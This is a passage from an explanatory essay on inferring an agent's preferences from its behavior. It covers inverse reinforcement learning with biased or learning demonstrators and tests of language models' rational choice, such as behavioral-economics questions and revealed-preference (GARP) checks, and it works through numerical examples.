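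Suppose an observer only wants to know which actions are best for the demonstrator in the environment where he watches her. He knows her discount factor and where her actions lead, and she takes every action at least occasionally. It then follows from the definition of Boltzmann rationality that, if he assumes she is Boltzmann-rational, he will correctly identify her best actions in every state if and only if they are the ones she takes most often in that state.

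The proof relies on the fact that her policy is always Boltzmann-rational under some reward function, so he will find one that fits. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes its best actions most often, so the best actions under the rewards he infers are the ones he saw most often. These are her true best actions exactly when the condition holds.

The observer can therefore be wrong about β, since the error only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant. The slips don't have to follow the exponential formula either. The observer can still tell which action is best if the demonstrator chooses it 90% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. But the naive walker goes into the doughnut shop more often than she walks past it, so at that door the observer will get her preference backwards.

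Even small errors about the discount factor are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate find that a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong account of where actions lead, can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. For example, if the walker in the park has a discount factor of 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.91, he may infer that she loses 910 by entering the park and gains 1,000 a step later, because these cancel at 0.91. At her real discount factor, the later gain is worth only 900 on entry, so someone with those rewards would lose 10 overall by entering and would avoid the park. Amounts a hundred times larger would have fitted her behavior just as well in his model, and the error would have been a hundred times larger. He might avoid this by preferring small rewards, but that is a further assumption.

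Skalse and Abate also conclude that inferred rewards may not carry over to a new environment, even if the model of the demonstrator is correct. This is a serious limitation for predicting what an agent will do when its circumstances or abilities change.

### When the demonstrator changes her mind

The discount factor is a particular concern when the demonstrators are people, because much research suggests that people don't discount exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the example of a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits of exercise have a reward of 30, with one step between each. A person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys the membership. When the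 time comes to exercise, she values it at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she doesn't do it.

According to a theorem, a discount function d never reverses a preference merely because time has passed if and only if d(t) is proportional to γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1, which means that discounting is exponential. Each extra day of waiting then reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, so the order of two plans never changes as they draw nearer. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the first day of waiting halves a reward's value, while going from thirty days to thirty-one reduces it by only about 3%.

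A person may want to exercise when she buys a gym membership but want to go home once she gets to the gym, so it isn't clear which policy is best for her. Skalse and Abate show that behavior is generally not enough to identify the correct optimal policy for such agents, even when the observer knows exactly how they discount the future.

An invented example shows one way this can happen. A person with k = 1 can choose between a treat worth 1.8 one step from now and a second treat, which is worth either 2 one step from now or 3 two steps from now. Both versions of the second treat have a present value of 1, compared with 0.9 for the first treat, so she makes the same choice now in either case. A step later, she would value the earlier version at 2 and the later version at 1.5. The first treat would then be worth 1.8 to her, so she would regret her choice only with the later version. If she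 discounted exponentially, any two rewards that she valued equally now would still be equal a step later.

The program for the walker got further because it considered only a few possible rewards, all of them attached to restaurants. That restriction is reasonable when a person is choosing where to eat lunch, but it is a large assumption to make about their goals in general.

### Learning the bias from data

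Shah and colleagues used their neural-network planner to avoid choosing a bias in advance. One version assumed the demonstrator was close to optimal, and the other first used tasks with known rewards to learn how she planned. Both versions assumed she planned the same way in similar environments.

The simulated demonstrators used six kinds of planner: an optimal one, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic one that looked only a few steps ahead, one that was overconfident about whether its moves would succeed, and one that was underconfident. Each had a version with Boltzmann noise and one without, making twelve demonstrators. They moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. The program had 8,000 demonstrations, and in the version with known rewards it received the rewards for 7,000 of them.

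The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that Shah and colleagues earned by acting on the rewards each method inferred. The first two methods used the same kind of network but trained it to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann-rational | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, assumed close to optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
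| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |

On average, learning the bias was better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network was not a very accurate planner, and its errors lowered the score by more than learning the bias raised it. For the naive demonstrator without noise, an exact planner that wrongly assumed she was optimal scored 96.1%, more than any method in the table. It beat both learning methods for every demonstrator without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works so well here because, if a biased agent eventually reaches the best square and stays there, an observer can find that square without understanding how she got there. With noise, the exact planner's score for the naive demonstrator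 fell to 47.7%.

They call the assumption of a constant bias very strong, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

### How a bias can help the observer

A bias can make a demonstrator's goal easier to infer, provided the observer knows what the bias is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between the same two cars under all four, so watching her removed almost none of the observer's uncertainty about which one she had. When she planned only three steps ahead, she tried to overtake by driving off the road if her reward function gave enough weight to speed. An observer who knew she was shortsighted could then rule out some of the reward functions, which reduced his uncertainty by about half.

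Noise can help for a similar reason. A perfect chooser always takes the better of two meals, whether it is better by 1 or by 9. A Boltzmann-rational chooser with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time in the first case and 99.99% in the second, so an observer who knows β can infer the size of the difference from the frequency, but one who doesn't know β can't.

Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality, including Boltzmann noise, in small random environments. For every kind except a distorted response to gains and losses, some strength of the bias made behavior more informative than perfect rationality did. But when the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, the inferences could be worse than if the observer had ignored the behavior. Assuming the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength, often led to much better inferences.

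These results come from simulations in which the experimenters chose the bias, but a real person's bias is harder to determine. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) instead take the rewards as known and estimate what a driver fails to notice. Their model assumes that a driver attends to objects that matter for her plan, but also habitually notices or ignores certain things. For instance, a driver from southern California might ignore ice and drive straight over it.

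One study simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to infer each driver's habits from 125 drives. The penalty was 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. The study could estimate a tendency to ignore cones better than a tendency to ignore parked cars, because the larger penalty meant that drivers usually noticed parked cars despite the habit, so the habit had little effect on their driving. A bias can therefore be hard to detect in the situations where it would do the most damage. The method also depends on knowing the drivers' rewards, because a driver who doesn't notice ice and one who doesn't mind skidding may drive the same way.

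### Using the model at the next level of capability

None of these experiments fits a model of a demonstrator's bias at one level of capability and tests it at another. The closest evidence comes from Chan and colleagues, who found that assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength is often good enough for inferring rewards. If a driver learns to plan five steps ahead instead of three, an observer who still assumes three may infer her rewards fairly well. Her driving may also become less informative about her rewards as she improves, as it did when the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead.

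A change in the kind of bias is more of a problem. Suppose the detour now takes seven minutes for the walker who values the café at 2.5 doughnuts. If she is sophisticated, the café by that route is worth 10/8 = 1.25 to her at the start, less than the 1.33 she gets from the nearer doughnut shop. She also knows she would give in on the short route. The table compares her with the naive walker and with one who doesn't discount at all, and shows what an observer would infer by treating all three as naive, with k = 1.

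| Walker | What she does | Inferred value of the café, in doughnuts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Sets out for the café and enters the doughnut shop on the way | Between 2 and 3 |
| Sophisticated | Goes straight to the nearer doughnut shop | Less than 2 |
| No discounting | Walks to the café | More than 3 |

The sophisticated walker predicts her own behavior better than the naive one does, but she looks more like someone who just wants a doughnut. If a single walker went through these three stages with the same preferences throughout, the observer would think she had lost interest in the café and then come to like it more than ever. A value of 2.5 predicts all three paths, but only if he updates his account of how she plans at each stage.

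He could do this by watching her again whenever her abilities change, in tasks where he already knows what she wants. But he needs to be sure that she still wants the same things in those tasks, which is easier with a hungry walker than with a newly trained AI system.

Greater capability can also reveal preferences that an agent's earlier behavior could not. An observer may first learn that the walker loves sunshine when she earns enough to move to a sunnier city and does so. A model that fitted all her earlier walks perfectly would not have predicted the move.

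## A learner watched while it improves

An observer who watches an agent improve can see which habits it gives up as well as which it has. Suppose a commuter in a new city can take route A, B or C to work. The routes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to her, but she must try them to find this out, and the observer sees only which one she takes. Over three months she takes A more and more often. Most people would say that she likes A best and is learning to get what she wants.

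### Improvement or decline

Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves a policy unchanged, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. They did not extend the argument to a series of policies, but the extension takes one line. Let R be the commuter's reward function throughout, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the planners that turn it into her policies in the three months. Then for each month k,

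(−p_k)(−R) = p_k(R) = π_k,

so the reversed planners, combined with −R, produce exactly the same trips. Every reward changes sign, so her improvement under R is a decline under −R.

| Month | A | B | C | Average reward under R (1, 0.5, 0) | Average reward under −R (−1, −0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

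Under R, she falls short of the best possible average by 0.45 in the first month and 0.05 in the third. Under −R, she wants to take C, and her shortfall grows from 0.55 to 0.95. Watching her for another year would not help distinguish R from −R, because the same algebra applies to every month. A map-reading test would not help either, because a rising score could mean that she is getting better at reading maps, or that she wants to fail and is getting worse at failing.

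To rule out −R, the observer must assume that her errors shrink relative to her true goal. This is a natural assumption about a commuter, but many reward functions remain possible. If the routes were worth 1, 0 and 0.9, her averages would also rise every month, from 0.67 to 0.69 to 0.90. With those values she would prefer C to B, so if roadworks closed A, the observer could not predict which of the other two she would take.

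### Two models of a learner

The idea of learning from an agent's progress is as old as inverse reinforcement learning. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that Stuart Russell asked in 1998 whether an observer could work out a reward function by watching an agent while it learns instead of afterwards. Russell also co-wrote *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which gives the most general recent answer.

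In the simplest setting, the learner chooses an action a_t at each step t and receives a reward R*(a_t) between 0 and 1. The observer sees the actions but not the rewards, and before each step estimates the whole reward function as R_t.

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret vanishes. After T steps,

T · max R*(a) − Σ R*(a_t) ≤ f(T),

where f grows more slowly than T. If f(T) = √T, the commuter can lose at most 10 over her first 100 trips and 100 over her first 10,000, so her average loss per trip falls from at most 0.1 to at most 0.01. The definition says nothing about how she learns.

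A Boltzmann learner has her own estimate R̂_t of the rewards, and chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βR̂_t(a)), the formula for random slips from the previous section. Her estimate approaches the truth:

Σ max |R̂_t(a) − R*(a)| ≤ f(T),

where the maximum is over actions and f again grows more slowly than T. Because β stays fixed, she never stops slipping. With β = 2, a commuter who knows exactly what the routes are worth still takes A on only 67% of her trips, B on 24% and C on 9%. Her mistakes about the routes vanish but her mistakes in choosing do not, so she is not a no-regret learner.

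Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the observer's success in three ways, each summed over all T steps:

- Best-response loss is the reward the observer would forgo by taking the best action according to R_t.
- Policy error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the Boltzmann policies for R_t and R*.
- Reward error is the largest difference between R_t(a) and R*(a) for any action.

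The observer succeeds if the total grows more slowly than T, since his average error then falls to zero.

### Copying the learner's last choice

With a no-regret learner, the observer can keep his best-response loss low by a very simple method. He gives a value of 1 to whichever route the commuter took yesterday and 0 to the others, so the best action according to his estimate is to copy her. His first guess, before he has seen anything, costs him at most 1. After that, he loses each day what she lost the day before. His total loss is therefore at most

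1 + Σ [max R*(a) − R*(a_t)] ≤ 1 + f(T),

where the sum runs over her first T − 1 trips. For example, if she takes B, C, A, B, A and A, she loses 0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 2. If he guesses C on the first day and then copies her, he loses 3.

He can also give a single answer at the end by naming the route she took most often. She took it on at least a third of her trips, so if it were worse than the best route by d, she would have lost at least dT/3. With f(T) = √T and 10,000 trips, d can be at most 0.03. Since A is better than the others by at least 0.5, the route she took most often must be A.

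When a learner moves between several states, the observer can copy her last action in each one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound this observer's loss by |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. The bound seems to need a further condition, because a wrong step may be irreversible. If one action led to a state with no way out, an observer who guessed wrong at first could lose nearly T, even if the learner never made a mistake.

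### What a settled learner does not reveal

An estimate that assigns 1 to yesterday's route and 0 to everything else is useful for copying the commuter, but it describes her tastes poorly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can do much better for no-regret learners in general.

Suppose the routes are worth either (1, 0.5, 0) or (1, 0.9, 0), and the commuter takes A every day from the start. She has no regret in either case. The observer sees the same trips in both cases, so he must give the same estimate x of route B's value. His daily errors, |x − 0.5| in the first case and |x − 0.9| in the second, add up to at least 0.4, so in at least one case his total error over T days is at least 0.2T. The published proof has the same structure, but compares a reward function that values all actions equally with one that values only the action the learner takes. The same behavior also fits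 two different Boltzmann policies, so the policy error can't go to zero either.

This matters if the city closes A, because the commuter then loses 0.5 per trip in the first case and only 0.1 in the second. Values of (1, 0, 0.5) also fit her behavior, so the observer doesn't know which route she would take instead.

A Boltzmann learner reveals more, since her slips show how much worse the other routes are, as with the two meals in the previous section. The observer treats the share of trips p_t(a) that she has made by each route as her Boltzmann policy, and calculates the differences in value:

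R_t(a) − R_t(b) = (1/β) ln(p_t(a) / p_t(b)).

If β is 2 and her shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, he infers reward gaps of about 0.5 between A and B and between B and C, which is correct. He has to fix the sum of the rewards in advance, since adding a constant to all of them does not change the shares. Her early trips distort the shares because she was still wrong about the routes, but they matter less as she makes more trips. If her total error grows like √T, his grows only slightly faster.

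The guarantee holds only after she has tried every route, and it is weaker the less often she takes her least favorite. With β = 20, she would take C about once in 500 million trips. A learner who rarely makes mistakes reveals very little about the options she avoids. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) found a related effect in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, where a robot helps a person who is still learning what she likes. People who do better on their own do not necessarily do better with the robot's help, because the robot also has to infer from their choices what rewards they received.

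Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify their results as follows.

| Learner | Setting | Best-response loss | Policy error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | One state | Proved | Impossible | Impossible |
| No-regret | Several states | Proved | Impossible | Impossible |
| Boltzmann | One state | Conjectured | Conjectured | Proved |
| Boltzmann | Several states | Conjectured | Conjectured | Proved |

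For a Boltzmann learner in one state, they conjecture that some method keeps the total policy error to the order of β√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions. Their proven result already gives part of this. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, acting on the estimates loses at most 2e in reward, so the average best-response loss also vanishes once the learner has tried every action. The conjecture would add a bound that covers her early steps and doesn't depend on how rarely she makes her least likely choice. They also state that a small policy error implies a best-response loss of the same order, f(T). Their proof supports only the weaker order √(T · f(T)), though this still grows more slowly than T.

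### Knowing how the agent learns

An observer can learn more from an agent that eventually stops making mistakes if he knows how it learns. Guo and colleagues study learners who choose repeatedly between options with random rewards. They prove that the observer's error in estimating an option's average reward can't in general shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times the learner tries that option. Even a lot of exploration may not let the observer estimate the rewards. If a learner picks at random for about T^(2/3) steps and then commits to the option with the best average, its average regret vanishes, but the observer can't infer from the timing of its choices how much better that option was.

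Other methods of learning do reveal it. In successive elimination, the learner tries all the remaining options equally often and drops one when its average reward falls behind the leader's by

2√(2 ln T / t),

where t is the number of times she has tried each. With T = 100,000, she would drop an option that is worse by 0.5 after about 370 tries, and one that is worse by 0.1 after about 9,200. An observer who knows the rule can therefore tell (1, 0.5, 0) from (1, 0.9, 0) by when she gives up on B.

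*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) assumes that at each improvement step, the learner's new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Q is the total reward she would expect from that action if she then followed her old policy, plus a bonus for varied choices whose size is set by the constant α. An observer who knows α, the discount factor and where actions lead can recover the reward function from two successive policies, except for differences that never affect behavior. In a small grid world, one such step raised a learner's score from −19.7 to 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered rewards scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

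This is an advantage over copying, which can only do about as well as the learner. The advantage also held despite some errors in the observer's assumptions. When the observer saw only samples of behavior and assumed the wrong α, it outscored learners that used three different methods of improvement, including one that improved at random. It scored slightly lower (3.65 against 3.99) than a learner that used Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

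Real learners sometimes get worse before they get better. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore assume only that the learner adjusts her policy in the direction that would increase her expected reward fastest. If θ_t stands for the numbers that define her policy, then

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α_t G_t ω,

where ω lists the weights she gives to different features of the world, G_t says how small changes in her policy would affect how often she encounters those features, and α_t is the size of her step (unrelated to Jacq and colleagues' α). The observer looks for the ω and α_t that best explain the changes he sees, but he requires every α_t to be positive. Without that requirement, he could reverse the signs of ω and of every α_t, and each predicted change would stay the same. This is the problem of the negated reward function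 again, and the requirement solves it by assuming that she is trying to improve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes more, namely that the observer knows the step size and that it is small.

### Paying the learner

The impossibility result for no-regret learners applies to an observer who only watches. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer who can also pay the learner can find out how much the learner values each action, up to an added constant, whatever no-regret method the learner uses.

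Suppose the observer offers the commuter a payment for each route. Every day he lowers the payment for the route she took and raises the others, keeping the total fixed. On average, the payments approach the point at which all three routes are equally attractive. If the routes are worth (1, 0.5, 0), he ends up paying her 0.5 more for B than for A. If they are worth (1, 0.9, 0), he pays her only 0.1 more. The commuter who takes A every day is no longer a problem for him, because staying on A gives her regret once the payment makes another route better.

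The number of rounds he needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is the precision he wants. For a single learner, *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) reduces this number's growth from cubic to linear in the number of actions. The paper also extends the method to games with several stages.

Payments work because the observer knows how much the learner values them. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a payment of 0.5 adds exactly 0.5 to the learner's reward. Someone who disliked money and always did the worst thing for herself would respond to the payments in the same way, so the observer has to assume that the learner values money. That assumption is easy to accept for a commuter, but it is harder to say what would serve as money for an AI system whose goals are unknown.

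### Demonstrators who never become good

Abdel Sadek and colleagues require the learner's errors to vanish eventually. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead combines several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. The observer specifies a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward, then keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their own limit. If the limits are correct, adding a demonstrator may exclude false reward functions but never the true one.

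In one experiment, the demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one portal. Kim and colleagues inferred rewards from the demonstrations and measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under those rewards. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. Under a standard method that assumes noisy optimality, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method treated the demonstrators' shared mistakes as evidence of what they wanted. In a second experiment, five demonstrators each knew how to use one arithmetic tool. A small language model trained on their behavior preferred a correct answer to one with a mistake 75% of the time, compared with 64% when trained on only one demonstrator.

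An observer could treat the commuter's three months as three demonstrators, with limits of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Those limits exclude −R, because her shortfalls under it are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. But to set them, he must already know roughly how well she is getting what she wants. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually. A reward function that values everything equally also satisfies any limits. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose the rewards that most favor the demonstrators over a policy that the observer knows or assumes is much worse.

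### If the bias persists or grows

The bound on the copying observer's loss, 1 + f(T), still holds if f grows as fast as T, but it is then of little use. Suppose the commuter wrongly believes that A is always jammed and settles on B, which is worth 0.5 to her. She loses 0.5 on every trip. An observer who copies her loses the same amount and wrongly concludes that B is her favorite. The method for Boltzmann learners fails in the same way. If her estimate of B settles at 1.2 instead of 0.5, the observer's estimate will too, and more trips will only make him more confident in it.

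A growing bias can be worse. Suppose the commuter's three months happened in reverse order, so that she took A on 90% of her trips at first and 40% at the end. If R is her true reward function, her shortfall grew from 0.05 to 0.45. An observer who assumes that errors shrink will reject R and may well accept −R, under which her shortfall fell from 0.95 to 0.55, even though the same assumption ruled out −R when she was improving. Errors can grow with skill even when the goal is certain, since in some chess positions stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones.

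All of these methods also assume that the goal stays fixed. Suppose a Boltzmann learner with β = 2 values the routes at (1, 0.5, 0) for a thousand trips and at (0.5, 1, 0) for the next thousand. Overall, she takes A and B about equally often, so the observer concludes that she values them equally, though she never did. An observer who copies her last choice adapts much faster but still learns only what she currently does.

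The commuter who gradually abandons A may be getting worse at pursuing a fixed goal, or she may be pursuing a changing goal without making mistakes. Her trips are the same in both cases. An observer can often ask a person whether her tastes have changed, and has some reason to trust the answer. For an AI system, the training that improves its skills may also change its goals.

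## Language models on tests of rational choice

Developers release language models in successive versions and in several sizes, so an observer can give a weaker and a stronger model the same test and compare their errors. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with sixteen questions that psychologists designed to reveal human biases. As the models improved, some departures from rational choice became rarer and others more common.

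### Sixteen questions for twelve models

Bini and colleagues tested three models from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The three were a large model, a smaller model of the same generation, and a model from the previous generation. All twelve date from 2022 to 2024. Each model answered sixteen questions 100 times each. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten concerned beliefs, such as the gambler's fallacy. The researchers counted an answer as rational if it agreed with expected utility theory or the laws of probability, and as human-like if it departed from them in the way most people do.

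Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to two of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly correct answers (of 10) |
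|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Across the four families, the large newer models gave human-like answers to preference questions 27 percentage points more often than their predecessors, and correct answers to belief questions 41 points more often. Compared with the smaller models of their own generation, they gave rational answers to preference questions 33 points less often and correct answers to belief questions 24 points more often. They also gave human-like answers to preference questions 22 points more often than the smaller models, but with only six questions this difference was not statistically significant.

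Size and generation are only rough measures of capability in this study. It treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning (88.7 against 86.5). Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar scores on the same exam (81.0 and 81.9), but Flash gave mostly correct answers to only half as many of the belief questions as Pro.

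In a forecasting task, six of the models saw a chart of a series in which each value was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock. The smaller models, like people, made forecasts as if that fraction were larger than it was. The large models came close to the true fraction when they forecast the next value, but overestimated it when they forecast five steps ahead. An error that shrinks with capability may therefore remain in a harder version of the same task.

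### Whether the human-like answer is a mistake

One preference question, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a further $500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the certain gain in the first part and the gamble in the second. But the two parts offer the same final amounts:

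| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Receive $1,000, then gain | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000, equally likely |
| Receive $2,000, then lose | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000, equally likely |

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like pair of answers all 100 times. Llama 3 70B took the certain option in both parts all 100 times. Bini and colleagues count only this second pair as rational, which is too narrow, since an agent that likes risk can consistently gamble both times. An agent that cares only about the average amount of money is indifferent between the options, because each averages $1,500, so it could give the human-like answers without violating any axiom.

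A small change to the amounts would rule out indifference. Suppose the certain gain and the certain loss are both $490. An agent that still gives the human-like answers prefers a certain $1,490 to the gamble, and the gamble to a certain $1,510. No agent that wants more money and cares only about final amounts would choose this way.

Even then, the choices might not be a mistake. Suppose the agent cares about gains and losses instead of final amounts, and values a gain of x at √x and a loss of x at −2√x. In the original question, the certain gain is worth √500 ≈ 22.4 and the first gamble ½√1000 ≈ 15.8. The certain loss is worth −44.7 and the second gamble −31.6. The agent therefore maximizes its expected value by choosing the certain gain and the second gamble, which are the human-like answers. As with the diner's menu, whether the choices are a mistake depends on whether the agent cares about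 how the options are presented.

There is some reason to treat a person's aversion to losses as a preference, because losing money can hurt even someone who ends up no poorer. A language model answering a question about such a loss neither gains nor loses any money. It may be expressing a preference of its own, predicting what a person would choose, or repeating an answer that its training text associates with a famous experiment. All three explanations fit the same answer here but predict different behavior elsewhere. For example, if a user asked for help managing a pension, a model that predicts human choices might recommend what most savers do, even if it harms them.

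Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases. When they told the models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility, rational answers to the preference questions rose by only about 4 points. On three of those questions, they added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers then fell by about 29 points. A warning should have helped if the human-like answers were simple slips, but the summary may have prompted the models to imitate the behavior it described.

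They conjecture that the preference answers became more human-like because developers relied more on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They attribute the improvement in beliefs to more data and computation. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) offers a little support for the first conjecture. It found that Llama 2 and 3 models mostly had transitive preferences, and that only versions trained to chat or follow instructions violated transitivity.

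A single goal, such as giving answers that people approve of, could explain both trends, since people tend to approve of correct facts and of preferences like their own. An observer who assumed Claude 2 had this goal might have predicted Claude 3 Opus's answers better than one who expected a more capable model to follow expected utility theory more closely in every respect. But this explanation was formed after the results were known, and sixteen questions are too few to test it.

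### Checking a list of purchases

Each of these questions tests for one known bias. Economists also have a test that covers everything utility maximization implies about a finite list of purchases. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends this test for language models.

Let p_t be the prices at purchase t and x_t the quantities that the agent buys, so that p_t · x_t is what it spends. The agent directly reveals a preference for x_t over x_s if it could have afforded x_s when it bought x_t:

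p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t.

A chain of such comparisons reveals a preference indirectly. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if the agent reveals a preference for x_t over x_s, directly or indirectly, then x_t cost at least as much as x_s when the agent bought x_s. Otherwise the agent could have bought x_t, which it seems to prefer, for less money.

Suppose a shopping assistant built on a language model buys coffee and tea for an office. In the first week, coffee costs $2 a packet and tea costs $1. In the second week, the prices are reversed.

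| | Assistant buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 4 coffees, 1 tea | $9 | $6 |
| Week 2 | 1 coffee, 4 teas | $9 | $6 |

Each week the assistant chose one purchase when the other was $3 cheaper, so its choices reveal a preference for each purchase over the other, which violates GARP. It spent $18 on ten packets that would have cost $12 if it had made the two purchases in the opposite order.

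Afriat's theorem, named after the economist Sydney Afriat, says that a list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the quantities explains them all. It is also equivalent to the existence of a number u_t and a positive number λ_t for each purchase such that, for every pair,

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t).

For the assistant, these inequalities require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. The left sides add up to zero and the right sides to a negative number, so no solution exists.

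The critical cost efficiency index measures how far the purchases are from consistency. It counts a comparison only if the agent could have afforded the alternative with a fraction e of what it spent:

p_t · x_s ≤ e (p_t · x_t).

The index is the largest e for which no violation of GARP remains (strictly, the upper limit of such values). The assistant's comparisons count only if 6 ≤ 9e, or e ≥ 2/3, so its index is 2/3. An agent that satisfies GARP scores 1.

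A score of 1 does not quite guarantee consistency. Suppose an agent buys 3 coffees and 1 tea when both cost $1, and 1 coffee and 3 teas when coffee costs $1 and tea $2. Both purchases cost $4 at the first prices, but at the second prices the first purchase costs $5 and the second $7. This violates GARP, but the comparison at the first prices no longer counts once e is even slightly below 1, so the index is still 1. Andrews proves that such exact ties have probability zero if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, the agent spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on that problem's prices and budget.

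In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgeting tasks involving risk, delay, sharing with others and food. Andrews reports that its average consistency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. But each task involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and such a test can detect inconsistency only if some of the budget lines cross. For instance, two purchases made at the same prices can never violate GARP, whatever was bought.

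An agent that always spends half its money on each of two goods also scores 1, because its choices maximize the product of the two quantities and so never violate GARP. This crude rule ignores what the goods are, so the agent would split its money equally even between insulin and chewing gum.

### A perfect score with two opposite rankings

Passing the test shows that some utility function fits, but not which one. Suppose the office gives a second shopping assistant $6 a week. It buys 1 coffee and 4 teas when coffee costs $2 and tea $1, and 4 coffees and 1 tea when the prices are reversed. Neither purchase was affordable in the other week, so the assistant's choices satisfy GARP. With c for coffees and t for teas, both of these utility functions explain its choices:

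U₁ = min(2c + t − 6, c + 2t − 5)

U₂ = min(2c + t − 5, c + 2t − 6).

In the first week, 2c + t is at most 6, so U₁ can't exceed 0 and U₂ can't exceed 1. A basket of 1 coffee and 4 teas reaches both limits. In the second week, c + 2t is at most 6, so the limits are 1 and 0, and a basket of 4 coffees and 1 tea reaches them. But U₁ gives the basket with more coffee a value of 1 and the other 0, while U₂ reverses these values. The test therefore would not show which basket the assistant would take if a supplier offered the office a free choice of the two.

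Offering the assistant both baskets would settle this question, and more purchases would narrow the possibilities further. But they would not rule out the reversed explanations described earlier, which Afriat's theorem excludes by assuming that the agent wants more of the goods and chooses well.

### Letting the model reason first

Newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so an experimenter can vary how much a single model reasons. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models from several families on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models that reasoned first satisfied them consistently more often. They regard models that don't reason first as too inconsistent for experiments that estimate a utility function.

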